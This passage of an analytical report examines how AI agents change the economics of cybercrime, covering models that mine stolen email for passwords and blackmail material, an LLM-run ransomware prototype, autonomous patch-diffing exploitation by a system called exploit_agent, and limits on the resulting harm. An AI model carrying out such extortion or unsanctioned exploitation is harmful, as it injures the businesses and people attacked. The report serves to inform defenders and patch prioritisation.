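The model's advantage over the conventional tool was larger in languages other than English. When the researchers translated a sample of the texts, the conventional tool found only 21 passwords in Arabic, Bengali and Mandarin, less than a tenth of its English total. The model's results varied by no more than 6% between languages. A gang may have left firms in Bangladesh alone because it couldn't read Bengali, and a model removes that obstacle at almost no cost.

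Material for blackmail is usually harder to recognise than a password. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet each employee's emails and asked it to describe the people that employee wrote to. It correctly identified a man who was having an affair with a colleague, based on remarks about groceries in some messages and secret meetings in others. The emails had been public for over 20 years, so the model's training data may have included discussions of them.

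Processing the whole collection this way would have cost several thousand dollars. If the total was $3,000, reading one person's mail cost $20, but finding the one affair meant paying for the whole collection, so a blackmailer would have needed a rich victim to make a profit. The price of the same task has fallen steeply since then. At a tenth of the old price, reading a mailbox would cost $2, and an attacker who had already broken in would have little reason not to read it.

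Infosecurity Magazine's *Record Number of Ransomware Victims and Groups in 2025* reports that Searchlight Cyber found ransomware groups using AI to analyse stolen data and help with negotiations. The magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%* reports that the analytics firm Chainalysis thinks threats based on stolen data may be helping to push up payments. The security vendor Securin (2026) also found chatbots managing negotiations, which lets a gang deal with more victims without adding staff. But AI was critical to only a small number of the campaigns it observed in 2025.

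### Ransomware for less than a dollar

*Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype from New York University that combines several of these steps. A language model controls the ransomware attack, from examining the victim's files to writing a ransom note that mentions them. A complete run used 23,000 tokens and cost about $0.70 at OpenAI's GPT-5 prices. That is about $30 per million tokens, three times what Fang and colleagues paid for most of their GPT-4 tokens in 2024, so the true cost was probably lower. Running an open model on one's own hardware would cost even less.

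Raz and colleagues argue that ransomware gangs preferred large victims because an attack required a team of skilled people. They cite average payouts of more than $2 million by 2025. If software does the team's work for less than a dollar, a gang can profit from victims it once considered too small. They also expect personalised ransom notes to persuade more victims to pay.

The 70 cents covers only the middle of an attack. In the experiments, the program was already running on the victim's computer, and the researchers did not model the break-in, the negotiation or the payment. Adding the $30 exploit from the earlier example would raise the total to about $31, still small compared with any likely ransom. A few hours of human negotiation would cost more than all the computing. The prototype supports the claim that one expensive part of the work has become cheap, but it doesn't show that extorting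 small victims is profitable.

### Whether cost was what protected small firms

Good security doesn't seem to be the reason small firms have been safe, so cheaper attacks could put them at greater risk. In the survey behind Sophos' *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), 34% of organisations with 100 to 250 employees stopped an attack before encryption or extortion, compared with 46% of those with 3,001 to 5,000.

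But attackers also targeted small firms. *Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet* (2025), by Coveware, a company that helps victims of extortion, describes a market split between gangs that carry out expensive, targeted break-ins at large enterprises and gangs that run cheap, high-volume campaigns against medium-sized companies. Akira, one of the high-volume gangs, used a single vulnerability to attack record numbers of victims in July and August 2025. It usually demanded less money than the targeted gangs, but an unusually high share of its victims paid.

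Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI cyber official who now works for the security vendor Halcyon, said attacks on small and medium-sized firms had risen 20% since 2023, according to Computer Weekly's *The 'year of AI'* (2026). Much of that rise came before criminals were using capable AI agents.

The shortage of attackers protected small firms from only some attacks. A dental wholesaler, for example, was always exposed through its widely used order portal. It was much safer from attacks that required studying that firm in particular, such as an attack on a stock-keeping program written by a former employee. AI agents add most to the risk of this second kind of attack.

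The available figures don't show ransomware gangs moving towards smaller victims. The *Cyber Extortion Review* (2026) from Veeam, Coveware's parent company, reports that companies with more than 10,000 employees made up 19% of Coveware's cases in the second quarter of 2026, up from 14%. Companies with 11 to 10,000 employees accounted for 75%, which leaves about 6% for those with 10 or fewer. The Record reports that the median payment tracked by Chainalysis rose from $12,738 in 2024 to nearly $60,000 in 2025, which Chainalysis attributes to gangs concentrating on larger victims.

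These figures are some evidence against Raz and colleagues' prediction, but they have gaps. A firm with eight employees is unlikely to hire a specialist like Coveware, and figures on payments leave out every victim who refuses to pay. Agents also make large companies cheaper to attack, so small firms could become a smaller share of victims even as more of them are attacked. Searchlight Cyber counted 7,458 victims on extortion sites in 2025, 30% more than the year before. A yearly breakdown of that total by firm size would test the prediction better than the median payment does.

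### What a small victim is worth

AI can lower the cost of an attack without increasing what the victim can pay. Chris Inglis, a former US National Cyber Director and a board member of the security company Semperis, said in CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* that the things people would pay to protect have not changed. Murray and colleagues report that their experts strongly agreed that a ransom depends more on the victim's finances, backups and insurance than on the attacker's skill. A model that reads a firm's accounts may help a gang demand the most the firm can pay, but the gang can't collect more than that.

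Recent payments show how much a tailored threat can earn from the right victim. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) puts the average payment in the second quarter of 2026 at $1.88 million and the median at $150,000. A few very large payments, notably from law firms, account for much of the difference. The Silent Ransom group had stolen the firms' legal records, mainly by deceiving people rather than with automated exploits, and threatened to publish them. Carlini and colleagues are right that a victim's secrets can be worth more than its locked files. But these large payments came from wealthy firms with very sensitive records, which are the kind of victim a targeted attacker should look for according to Herley's theory.

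If each attempt costs $3 and 5% succeed, an attacker profits from any victim worth more than $60 on average. A firm with forty employees could pay many times that. Most individuals are less promising targets because, as Herley observed, a private email or social media account is hard to turn into money. Cheap agents are therefore likely to extend extortion to small businesses well before they make it worthwhile to study ordinary households one at a time. Even attacks on businesses are profitable only if the attacker can turn access into money cheaply.

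Some small firms are also worth attacking because they offer a way into larger ones. Kaspersky, a security company, found that ransomware detections among small and medium-sized Indian businesses rose from 3.18% in the first quarter of 2025 to 4.07% a year later. Its manager for India told Business Standard, in *How ransom attacks on small businesses open doors to larger organisations*, that attackers both extort these businesses and use them to reach larger partners. The dental wholesaler may hold little worth stealing, but if a large hospital group orders from it, a convincing fake invoice sent from the wholesaler's email account could be worth far more to an attacker than its customer list.

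### Attackers who don't need a profit

Carlini and colleagues modeled only attackers who want money. They reasoned that governments already have all the resources they need, so the language models of early 2025 would probably not help them much. Vapor Panda's espionage campaign with ARTEX has since made that doubtful.

An intelligence agency doesn't need each attack to pay for itself, but it has limited skilled staff. Suppose it ranks possible targets by importance and has enough staff to attack the first 50. If AI agents let the same staff handle 500, the agency can also attack the next 450, which might include subcontractors, local authorities and small research groups. The extra capacity changes little for the ministry at the top of the list, which the agency would have attacked anyway. A shortage of skilled attackers can therefore protect minor targets from governments as well as from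 criminals.

People with political motives may benefit even more directly. Herley notes that a criminal who wants money still has most of the difficult work to do after breaking in, while someone who wants to deface a website or publish a celebrity's files is almost done. Easier break-ins therefore remove most of the work of such an attack. The French-speaking hacker in Anthropic's report didn't need any victim to pay, and saboteurs don't either. Raz and colleagues list state-aligned groups among the likely users of a system like theirs, because it can destroy files as well as encrypt them.

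The victim's ability to pay doesn't limit the damage these attackers do. A small water company with no money for a ransom could still attract someone who wants to cut off a town's supply. Small firms may also suffer from attacks aimed at others. The US and British governments attributed NotPetya to Russia and said its purpose was to destabilise Ukraine, according to an article reposted on the mailing list BreachExchange. It also spread to businesses around the world, including the law firm DLA Piper and the shipping company Maersk.

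## Mass exploitation of known vulnerabilities

A flaw in widely used software lets an attacker reach many victims with the same work, and the flaws that are easiest to exploit are often ones the maker has already fixed, known as n-days. The dental wholesaler lost its customer records through such a flaw, nine days before its contractor was due to install the patch. Cheap labour should matter especially for n-days, because somebody has already found the flaw, which is the hardest part of the work.

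### Why a published fix helps attackers

An attacker who wants a zero-day has to search a whole program without knowing whether it contains a usable flaw. A patch removes most of that search, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of the program, and the changed lines tend to show where the flaw is. According to a Hindustan Times account of Google's research, an AI working on an n-day (an already known flaw) has far less to read, mainly the two versions of the code and the developer's notes on what changed.

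Attackers could always compare the patched and unpatched versions of a program to find the flaw, but this was slow, and someone still had to write an exploit. In tests, AI agents now reproduce a published flaw for a few dollars. The task also meets both of Heelan's conditions for industrialisation.

A patch protects a system only after the owner installs it, and many owners take months to do so or never do. Zero Day Clock, a website that compiles public data on exploitation, reports that in the first week of September 2026 people were still trying flaws with CVE numbers from 2017 and 2018 against decoy machines. One flaw was in a tool for testing web software and the other was in Fortinet's firewalls. Some machines have no patch to install. According to Hindustan Times, the manufacturer Danfoss said that most of the French supermarket refrigeration systems that failed in cyberattacks in October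 2026 were older models that no longer received patches.

Each disclosure therefore starts a race between attackers, who need a working exploit and a list of exposed systems, and owners, who have to notice the announcement, check that the update won't break anything and install it. Attackers sometimes get a head start. Before the official fix for two PHP flaws came out on 21 October, a video of an attack and an early copy of the corrected code were already public.

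In the third quarter of 2026, attackers exploited high-severity flaws an average of three days after disclosure, according to data from the security company Rapid7 reported in Help Net Security's *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (2026). The average covers only flaws that attackers exploited. Rapid7 counted 43 newly exploited flaws of high or critical severity that quarter, and attackers ignored thousands of others.

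### Earlier exploits and more exploits

AI could increase the harm from known vulnerabilities (n-days) by helping attackers write exploits sooner, while more systems are still unpatched, or by helping them write exploits for flaws they would otherwise have ignored.

To see the effect of speed, suppose that 100,000 systems run a vulnerable program and that every 30 days the owners patch half of those that remain. The number still vulnerable after t days is

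100,000 × 0.5^(t ÷ 30)

An attacker whose exploit is ready on day 1 instead of day 20 finds about 97,700 vulnerable systems instead of about 63,000, or 1.55 times as many. The table shows how much this ratio depends on the speed of patching.

| Time owners take to patch half | Vulnerable on day 1 | Vulnerable on day 20 | Gain from the earlier exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 90,600 | 13,800 | 6.6 times |
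| 30 days | 97,700 | 63,000 | 1.55 times |
| 180 days | 99,600 | 92,600 | 1.08 times |

Faster exploits increase risk most for owners who patch fairly quickly. A group of firms that patches half its systems within a week used to be mostly protected when an exploit took 20 days to appear, but an exploit on day 1 arrives before most of those systems are patched. Firms that take six months to patch were already exposed to the slower exploits.

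Rapid7's figure suggests that attackers have already made much of this gain on the flaws they want to exploit. If they usually have an exploit on day 3, having it on day 1 would let them reach only 5% more systems at the 30-day patching rate.

The number of flaws that attackers exploit has far more room to grow. By Google's count, attackers exploited about one in 431 of the flaws disclosed in 2026. If cheap exploits raised that share to one in 100, attackers would exploit 4.3 times as many. In a month with 10,740 disclosures, like August 2026, they would exploit about 107 flaws instead of 25. If every exploit also arrived on day 1 instead of day 20, attackers would have 6.7 times as many openings, counting each flaw on each system separately.

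The harm would probably grow by less than that. Attackers presumably choose the most useful flaws first, so the other 82 would tend to affect less popular programs or require a login. The same machine can also have several flaws, and a second way into a company adds little for an attacker who already has one.

The example also assumes that attackers reach every vulnerable system as soon as the exploit is ready, but a bottleneck elsewhere in the attack chain may limit how many systems they can exploit. The patching rate also varies. Owners patch faster when they hear about attacks, so using an exploit early may shorten the period in which it works. But a few owners never patch, and attackers can still reach their systems years later.

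### What Google counted

The best available count is in Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), which covers January 2025 to August 2026. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* reports that monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. Only 0.23% of the vulnerabilities disclosed that year were seen in real attacks.

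The monthly averages in the table come from Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*, except the n-day averages, which are the difference between the two rows above them.

| | 2025 | January to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited flaws, total | 127 | 141 |
| Exploited flaws per month | 10.5 | 18 |
| Zero-days per month | 8 | 11 |
| N-days per month | About 2.5 | About 7 |

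Attackers exploited more flaws in eight months than in all of the previous year, and n-days account for about 60% of the increase in the monthly rate. Zero-days' share of the increase would have been even smaller without August, when Google counted 22. They averaged about 9.4 a month in the other seven months, not far above the 2025 level.

The estimate for n-days is sensitive to small changes in the data. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), Google's yearly review, reports 90 zero-days for 2025. That is 7.5 a month, which leaves about three n-days a month, so n-day exploitation rose by a factor of between two and three. Google's researchers also warn that monthly counts in the tens can change because of vendors' disclosure schedules or a few busy campaigns, according to ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*.

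Zero Day Clock, which combines several public catalogues, found 674 flaws newly listed as exploited in the first eight months of 2026, almost five times Google's 141. A catalogue may list a flaw years after its disclosure, whereas Google counted only flaws that were both disclosed and exploited within those eight months, according to Greig's article for The Record, *Google* (2026). Attackers also had hardly any time to exploit flaws disclosed in late August before Google's count ended. One in 431 is therefore a low estimate of the chance that a flaw will ever be useful to an attacker.

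### How much of the rise comes from AI

Google's researchers write that a "possible" cause is that attackers find it easier or more efficient to use AI on patches and proofs of concept than to look for new zero-days. The pattern fits that explanation, since agents have made it cheap to turn published information into exploits.

The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) gives direct evidence that some attackers use AI this way. It describes APT45, a North Korean group that sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse different CVEs and check proofs of concept. Google thinks the resulting collection of exploits would have been impractical to manage without AI. This is evidence of the second effect in the example, because the group was covering more flaws as well as working faster.

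Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam gave ITPro two possible explanations for the slow growth in zero-days. Either AI models aren't yet good enough to find important ones in large numbers, or attackers are finding them and keeping them secret, which he considers less likely. The first explanation no longer fits the best models, since Claude Mythos found zero-days in every major operating system, but it may still fit the cheaper models that many attackers use. Attackers who will take any victim may also have little reason to look for zero-days while so many systems lack old patches.

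A rise in disclosures could increase exploitation even if attackers' methods stayed the same. If attackers exploited a constant share of new flaws, twice as many disclosures would mean twice as many exploited flaws. Disclosures were growing long before capable agents existed. Greig cites US government figures showing that yearly CVE submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025. Part of the growth is administrative, because the CVE programme has allowed more organisations to issue CVE numbers. For this reason, Zero Day Clock does not divide the number of exploited flaws by the number disclosed.

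Disclosures of flaws that Google rates as high-risk also rose, from 131 in January 2026 to 350 in August. Google attributes the rise to a wider range of affected vendors and to vendors publishing many flaws at once. Attackers exploited 75 high-risk flaws in those eight months, compared with 28 in all of 2025. Some of that increase would probably have happened even if no attacker had used AI.

Defenders' own use of AI may be adding to the supply of n-days. Half of the flaws that Google identified as probably found by AI let an attacker run code on the victim's machine, compared with 26% of the others. Hacktron's AI research agent found one such flaw in BeyondTrust, software for managing remote access. One group of attackers exploited it within four days of disclosure, and five more within seven. The discovery let BeyondTrust's customers protect themselves, but it also led attackers to the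 flaw. Google treats such cases as an early indicator, not an established trend.

Better detection could also explain part of the rise. Charrier and colleagues caution that their data cover only exploitation that was detected and disclosed. Routers and other network-edge devices usually lack the monitoring software found on office computers, so better monitoring there would raise the count even if attacks stayed constant. They also found that Chinese espionage groups were already exploiting flaws closer to disclosure in 2025, and suggest that the groups had become better at developing exploits and sharing them with each other.

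Rapid7's evidence points to a smaller role for AI. Only 8% of the threat reporting it tracked in the third quarter of 2026 described AI as a working part of an attack. Christiaan Beek, who runs its intelligence team, said that AI had caused an explosion in the discovery of flaws, but that a matching explosion in exploitation "hasn't materialized". The 8% is probably too low, because a victim's records show what an exploit did but often not who or what wrote it. But a great deal of AI use would have to go undetected for AI to be the main cause of the attacks investigators see.

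These figures suggest that n-day exploitation has really increased and that AI probably contributed. They can't show how much of the increase is due to AI rather than to more disclosures and better detection. A stronger test would compare similar flaws disclosed in 2024 and 2026 to see whether attackers exploited a larger share of the 2026 flaws within, say, 30 days.

### A system that attacks new patches by itself

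In September 2026, Google had not yet seen attackers use fully autonomous systems against real targets, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026). The November edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes attacks by one such system, exploit_agent, which ran on a server that its operator had left open to the internet.

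The system used several language models, some of them on the operator's own hardware. It ran round the clock, comparing popular web applications before and after each patch announcement. When it identified the flaw that a patch had fixed, it drafted an exploit and used it against websites that still ran the old version, without needing anyone's approval. It therefore automated the steps from reading a patch to attacking unpatched systems, where cheap labour should help most.

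Google's analysts found stolen data on the same server, along with scripts for guessing passwords and installing webshells, which are hidden back doors on web servers. One script removed webshells that rival attackers had planted. Help Net Security reports that comments in a configuration file were in Russian and one labelled the system a "pilot". The operator seemed most interested in French websites in media, entertainment and education.

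Much less is known about how well it worked. NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* points out that Google did not give the number of victims or name the operator. Google also did not establish that any of the data was stolen using an exploit the system wrote. The operator may have used stolen passwords or older exploits instead.

Google analyst Kelli Vanderlee went somewhat further in Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input*, saying that the attacker used AI to automate exploitation "to gain unauthorised access to organisations". Her statement implies that at least some break-ins succeeded, but it doesn't give a success rate, and nobody can work out the cost of each successful break-in without knowing the number of attempts.

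The headline of Otto (2026), *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, describes more automation than the published evidence establishes. The system needed no human between the patch and the exploit, but a person may have run the scripts for later stages and decided what to do with the data. Google also has a product to sell, and it recommends its own AI defence service after describing these attacks in *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived*.

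Google's report also covers a campaign whose reach is easier to judge. In late August 2026, attackers were exploiting two flaws in PaperCut, a program that offices use to manage printers. Together, the flaws let a stranger run commands on the server without a password. Security researchers used AI to build working exploits within a day of disclosure. Four days after disclosure, a security company saw one attacker hitting hundreds of organisations. The attacker had probably used AI to help build the exploit and choose the targets. At the 30-day patching rate in the example, 91% of systems would still have been vulnerable by then.

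People may have directed much more of the PaperCut campaign than they did with exploit_agent, but the difference hardly matters to a company with an unpatched print server. The attacker took over the most powerful account on one company's network within minutes of getting in.

### Mass exploitation without AI

Attackers have exploited single flaws on a huge scale since worms like Slammer, so a campaign against hundreds of organisations is not in itself a sign that the attackers used AI. More recent campaigns have often used zero-days. In 2023, criminals using the name CL0P exploited a zero-day in MOVEit, a file-transfer program, and stole data from organisations around the world.

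A similar campaign in 2025 hit companies that used Oracle's E-Business Suite, which handles functions such as finance and orders. Charrier and colleagues trace the exploitation back to at least 9 August, weeks before Oracle released a patch, with suspicious activity as early as 10 July. In late September, someone claiming to belong to CL0P emailed executives at many organisations, saying the group had their data.

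In both cases a skilled team prepared one exploit and then used it on many customers of the same product. An agent would have added little because the break-ins were so uniform. Prompt patching could not have protected the earliest victims because no patch was available.

These campaigns were large but infrequent. FIN11, the main user of the CL0P name, or associated groups exploited zero-days in four of the five years from 2021 to 2025. If the supply of good exploits limits such a group, agents that turn patches into exploits could let it attack a new product every few weeks. Each campaign would reach fewer systems than a zero-day campaign because some owners would already have patched, but the total across campaigns could still be larger.

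That change should lead attackers to exploit a wider range of software, including products they used to ignore. Google's data shows little sign of this so far. Infosecurity Magazine reports that exploitation remained concentrated on systems at the edge of networks, which have been favourite targets for years. John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat team, said in Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* that attackers mostly "are still going after known, unfixed issues".

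### Deciding what to patch first

Large companies face more new flaws than they can fix at once, so they often postpone fixing those not known to have been exploited. This has been sensible. When writing an exploit took days of skilled labour, most flaws were not worth the effort, so a flaw without an exploit was likely to remain without one.

A small rise in the share of exploited flaws would make the policy much riskier. Suppose that a company's software has 300 new flaws a year, each with the same independent chance of exploitation. If that chance is one in 431, there is a 50% chance that attackers somewhere will exploit at least one of them. If it is one in 100, the chance rises to 95%, even though attackers would still ignore 99% of flaws.

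Reports of exploitation also arrive late. There is usually no known attack on the day a flaw is disclosed, so the lack of one doesn't show whether the flaw is useless to attackers or an AI agent is about to finish an exploit. Exploitation begins an average of three days after disclosure, and a company that waits for confirmed attacks before acting may learn of them only when its own server is attacked.

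The owner would do better to ask whether an agent could exploit the flaw without help from anyone inside. Of the 43 flaws in Rapid7's count, 34 required neither a login nor any action by a user. Such a flaw on an internet-facing system should be fixed first, even if nobody has reported an attack. The standard severity score isn't enough to identify these cases because it doesn't show whether a particular company's system is reachable from outside. A flaw that requires a valid account on an internal machine can usually wait longer.

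Google recommends replacing "unprioritized mass-patching" with priorities based on intelligence about attackers, supported by automated repair. Fewer than 1% of flaws are exploited, so treating every patch as an emergency would waste a lot of work. But this intelligence comes from past attacks, so it protects later victims better than the first ones. Companies could rely on it for most flaws, but for systems that attackers can easily reach, they could assume an exploit is coming as soon as the patch is out.

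In May 2026 CERT-In, India's cybersecurity agency, asked organisations to fix actively exploited flaws on internet-facing systems within 12 hours where feasible. A dental wholesaler whose contractor visits once a month can't meet that target by hand. Automatic updates would have protected its portal, though they might have broken it. Larger organisations are more limited in how fast they can repair their systems. A machine that no longer receives patches needs to be taken off the internet or replaced.

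The supply of easy flaws may eventually shrink. Google's Francis deSouza expects developers to build AI checks into their work and produce code that is harder to exploit than ever. But *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever* (deSouza, 2026) describes a "critical window of risk" before then, while defenders are still repairing existing software.

When exploitation begins within days, owners also have to consider that an attacker may have broken in before they patched. A patch closes the flaw but doesn't remove a webshell the attacker has already installed. After attackers exploited flaws in Citrix's NetScaler devices in September 2026, Charles Carmakal of Google's incident-response company Mandiant advised customers to look for signs of a break-in before patching.

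## What limits the harm from cheaper attacks

Agents have made attempted attacks cheap, and attackers are exploiting more known flaws than before, but harm won't necessarily grow as fast as costs fall. The Golden Gate Institute's *The Cybersecurity Equilibrium*, which includes comments from a panel, explains this by treating cybersecurity as an equilibrium, a balance between parties who react to each other. If one task becomes cheaper, attackers run into another limit, or defenders and police respond, so successful attacks may increase much less than the savings suggest.

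### What free exploits would buy

Suppose a gang spends $10,000 on an average operation, including $2,000 on exploitation. If AI makes exploitation free, an operation costs $8,000, and the same budget buys 1.25 times as many. If AI instead cuts the cost of every step by 90%, an operation costs $1,000 and the budget buys ten times as many. In general,

growth in operations = 1 ÷ (1 − s × c)

where s is the share of the cost that AI affects and c is the size of the cut. If AI cuts 90% from everything except negotiation and money laundering, which together cost $2,500, an operation costs $3,250 and the gang can run 3.1 times as many. Negotiation and laundering then make up 77% of the cost, so even cheaper exploits would hardly help.

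The calculation assumes that the gang's budget limits the number of operations, but often the limit is that an attack isn't worth the money. If one kind of victim yields $9,000 on average, an operation loses $1,000 at the old cost and earns $1,000 once exploitation is free. If there are thousands of such victims, a 20% saving could lead to thousands of attacks that nobody attempted before. The factor of 1.25 is therefore a good guide for attacks that were already profitable, but it can be far too low for attacks that were almost profitable.

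### Steps that were already cheap

Automating a step adds little if attackers already found it easy. Many ransomware gangs buy access to companies' systems from brokers, criminals who break in and sell that access. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Chainalysis traced $14 million in payments to brokers in 2025 and $820 million in ransoms, so the brokers' income was 1.7% of the ransoms. Chainalysis can't trace every payment, and the figure leaves out gangs that break in themselves, but it suggests that free access would add little to the profits of gangs that buy it.

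Lauren Winchester of the insurer Travelers said that most ransomware crews haven't needed AI to find new ways in, as Hinton reports in *Ransomware Crews Haven't Needed AI To Get In* (2026). Vulnerable remote-access services and cheap access from brokers still work. Beazley Security's *AI drives 36% surge in disclosed vulnerabilities* (2026) supports this, reporting that stolen passwords accounted for 67% of the ransomware intrusions the company investigated in the second quarter of 2026, down from 74% in the first.

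An attacker takes the cheapest reliable route, and buying a password or deceiving an employee can cost less than a new exploit. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* calls this substitution. But agents can make these routes cheaper too. Help Net Security reports a case, investigated by Google's incident responders, in which an attacker took over an organisation's cloud systems and used agents there to collect thousands of other organisations' passwords and keys in under six hours. Even so, more passwords lead to more victims only if somebody has time to use them.

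### The steps that still need people

Ransomware gangs seem to pay most for the labour of breaking in. A gang typically provides the software and infrastructure, while affiliates break into the victim's network for a share of the ransom. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Attacks Rise as Rival Gangs Vie For Market Supremacy* (2026) reports that affiliates usually receive 70% to 80%. The founder of a gang called The Gentlemen lured affiliates away from a rival, Qilin, by offering 90%. These shares include profit and a reward for risk, so they don't measure costs. But gangs would have little reason to compete this hard for affiliates if software could easily replace them.

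Agents now do part of this work, as the campaigns with Claude and ARTEX showed. Gaining entry may have sped up more than the later steps. OKDIARIO's *La era de los ataques autónomos con IA ha llegado* (2026) cites Kaspersky's finding that attackers using another agent framework, CyberStrikeAI, against educational institutions in Africa and Latin America needed two minutes to gain a foothold and three to four days to take over the network. Coveware still described the extortion cases it handled in the second quarter of 2026 as "hands-on-keyboard" intrusions, and attackers moved from machine to machine in 76% of them.

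Check Point obtained the internal chats of a gang called The Gentlemen and found a core of about nine operators, with affiliates doing much of the other work. The gang's administrator used AI coding tools to build its control panel in about three days, but there was no evidence that AI carried out the attacks itself, according to @IT's *2026年上半期ランサムウェア動向まとめ アサヒを襲ったQilinが首位* (2026).

Some of the most profitable attacks still depend on attackers talking to their victims. The Silent Ransom group, which extorted large sums from law firms, phoned employees while posing as IT support. In some cases its members walked into an office and persuaded staff to let them use a computer. An AI agent can research the firm and write the script, but a person still has to go to the office.

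Laundering ransoms has become less of an obstacle because gangs can hire specialists. Chainalysis' *2026 Crypto Crime Report Introduction* (2026) describes networks that sell laundering as a service. A lone operator with AI agents therefore doesn't need to know how to launder money, though the service presumably takes a share of every ransom. Many gangs also use the same networks, which gives police a common target. Chainalysis credits action against laundering networks, among other things, with limiting ransomware income in 2025.

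Chatbots already handle some negotiations, but they can't do much about a victim who sees no reason to pay.

### Victims who run out or refuse to pay

Attackers also tend to gain less from each additional attack. One of the institute's panelists said that when an easy exploit appears, ransomware gangs all use it immediately, and within a couple of weeks they have "used up" the vulnerable organisations and must wait for the next exploit. An agent that attacks those organisations in two days instead of two weeks doesn't increase their number. But agents can shorten the wait by turning the next patch into an exploit, and they can get into organisations where the standard exploit fails.

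Attackers can run out of victims willing to pay before they run out of vulnerable ones. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) estimates the share of victims who paid after each of four of CL0P's zero-day campaigns. The last column is the number of victims multiplied by that share.

| Product and year | Organisations affected | Share that paid | Implied payments |
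|---|---|---|---|
| Accellion, 2021 | More than 100 | Close to 25% | 25 or more |
| GoAnywhere, 2023 | 100–150 | Close to 20% | 20–30 |
| MOVEit, 2023 | 2,000–3,000 | About 2.5% | 50–75 |
| Cleo, 2024 | Several hundred | None recorded | None recorded |

CL0P's MOVEit campaign had about 20 times as many victims as its GoAnywhere campaign, but only two to three times as many payments. These estimates are based on cases that Coveware handled, and the campaigns differed in more than the number of victims. Many MOVEit victims could work out what CL0P had taken, and the data stolen in the Cleo campaign wasn't very sensitive. But in the Oracle campaign of 2025, CL0P stole sensitive data from companies that mostly couldn't tell what had been taken, and it still made very little money.

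Companies have learned that paying for silence does them little good. They usually still have to notify regulators, and they can't check whether the gang has deleted the data. Infosecurity Magazine's *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks* (2026) describes how the South African company MIP Holdings paid The Gentlemen to delete stolen data, but the gang then started listing MIP's clients on its leak site. Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) reports that the Silent Ransom group's leaked chats named several victims that had paid to keep their cases secret. A newly formed gang has no record of keeping its word, so if cheaper attacks bring in many new gangs, victims could become even less willing to pay.

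The Golden Gate Institute would call these refusals a thermostatic effect, in which more attacks provoke a response that makes further attacks less rewarding. This one took years to develop, and it is weaker when the attacker has encrypted the victim's files. In a survey by Sophos (2026), 48% of victims whose data the attackers had encrypted paid the ransom. In Coveware's second-quarter cases, 15% of victims paid when the attackers had only stolen data. The samples differ, but the gap is wide. Coveware says some gangs gave up encryption partly because it takes a lot of labour, and expects others to return to it. Agents could greatly reduce the cost of that labour.

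Higher insurance premiums would give companies another reason to improve their security, and a surge in ransomware pushed prices up quickly in 2021. But US prices fell for the eighth quarter in a row in early 2026, according to Hinton's *Cyber Insurance Losses Rise As Prices Keep Falling, NAIC Report Shows* (2026).

### When noise deters an attacker

Google's researchers write that current agent frameworks "trade stealth for velocity". They leave traffic and traces of code that make them easier to catch, according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits with no human in the loop* (2026). Whether that puts an attacker off depends on what the attacker loses by being noticed. With that loss added to the earlier break-even rule, an attempt is worth making if

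chance of success × gain > cost of the attempt + chance of detection × loss from detection

In the earlier example of an unreliable agent, an attempt cost $3 and had a 5% chance of bringing in $1,000, so the expected profit was $47. If defenders notice 60% of attempts, attackers still make money as long as each detection costs them less than about $78. The cost may well be lower than that for a criminal who loses only a rented server and moves on to the next firm. For a spy using a zero-day worth $500,000, even a 10% chance of exposing it adds $50,000 to the expected cost.

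Using a method against more targets also makes it more likely to be discovered and blocked. If each target has a 1% chance of reporting an attack, a campaign against 50 organisations has a 39% chance of producing at least one report, and a campaign against 2,000 is practically certain to. A security company that learns of the method can then block it for all its customers. The institute points out that attackers can avoid this by spreading attacks across organisations that don't share information. Discovery also matters little if the method is a list of default passwords, which every defender already knows about. An agent that changes its approach for each target is also harder for defenders to recognise.

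Detection stops an attack in progress only if a person or program responds in time. A noisy attacker is easier to stop at a bank with analysts on duty all night than at the dental wholesaler, where nobody looks at the logs until the contractor's next visit. So noise helps organisations that were already well defended more than it helps the small firms that agents have made worth attacking. Google also expects the frameworks to become stealthier.

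Fear of retaliation restrains some attackers even when they could get away unnoticed. The institute cites a ransomware gang that apologised after an affiliate attacked a children's hospital. Governments hold back partly because their own systems are vulnerable, but a war could remove that restraint. Cheap tools also enable attacks by people who have less to fear or who underestimate the danger.

Police action has had mixed results. In the third quarter of 2026, police in Spain and Germany dismantled the gang KillSec and arrested three people, including a suspected operator aged 16. Help Net Security's *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (2026) reports that 42 gangs listed victims for the first time in the same quarter. Some of them may be old gangs under new names. Criminals released a new version of StealC, a program that steals passwords, within four days of another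 police operation.

### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Defenders have a bottleneck of their own. AI makes it cheap for both sides to find flaws, but somebody still has to check each report, write a fix, test it and get it installed. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* uses the word "bugonomics" for the economics of this work and breaks the cost of a repair campaign into five parts:

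total cost = finding + checking + proving impact + preparing the fix + reviewing and releasing it

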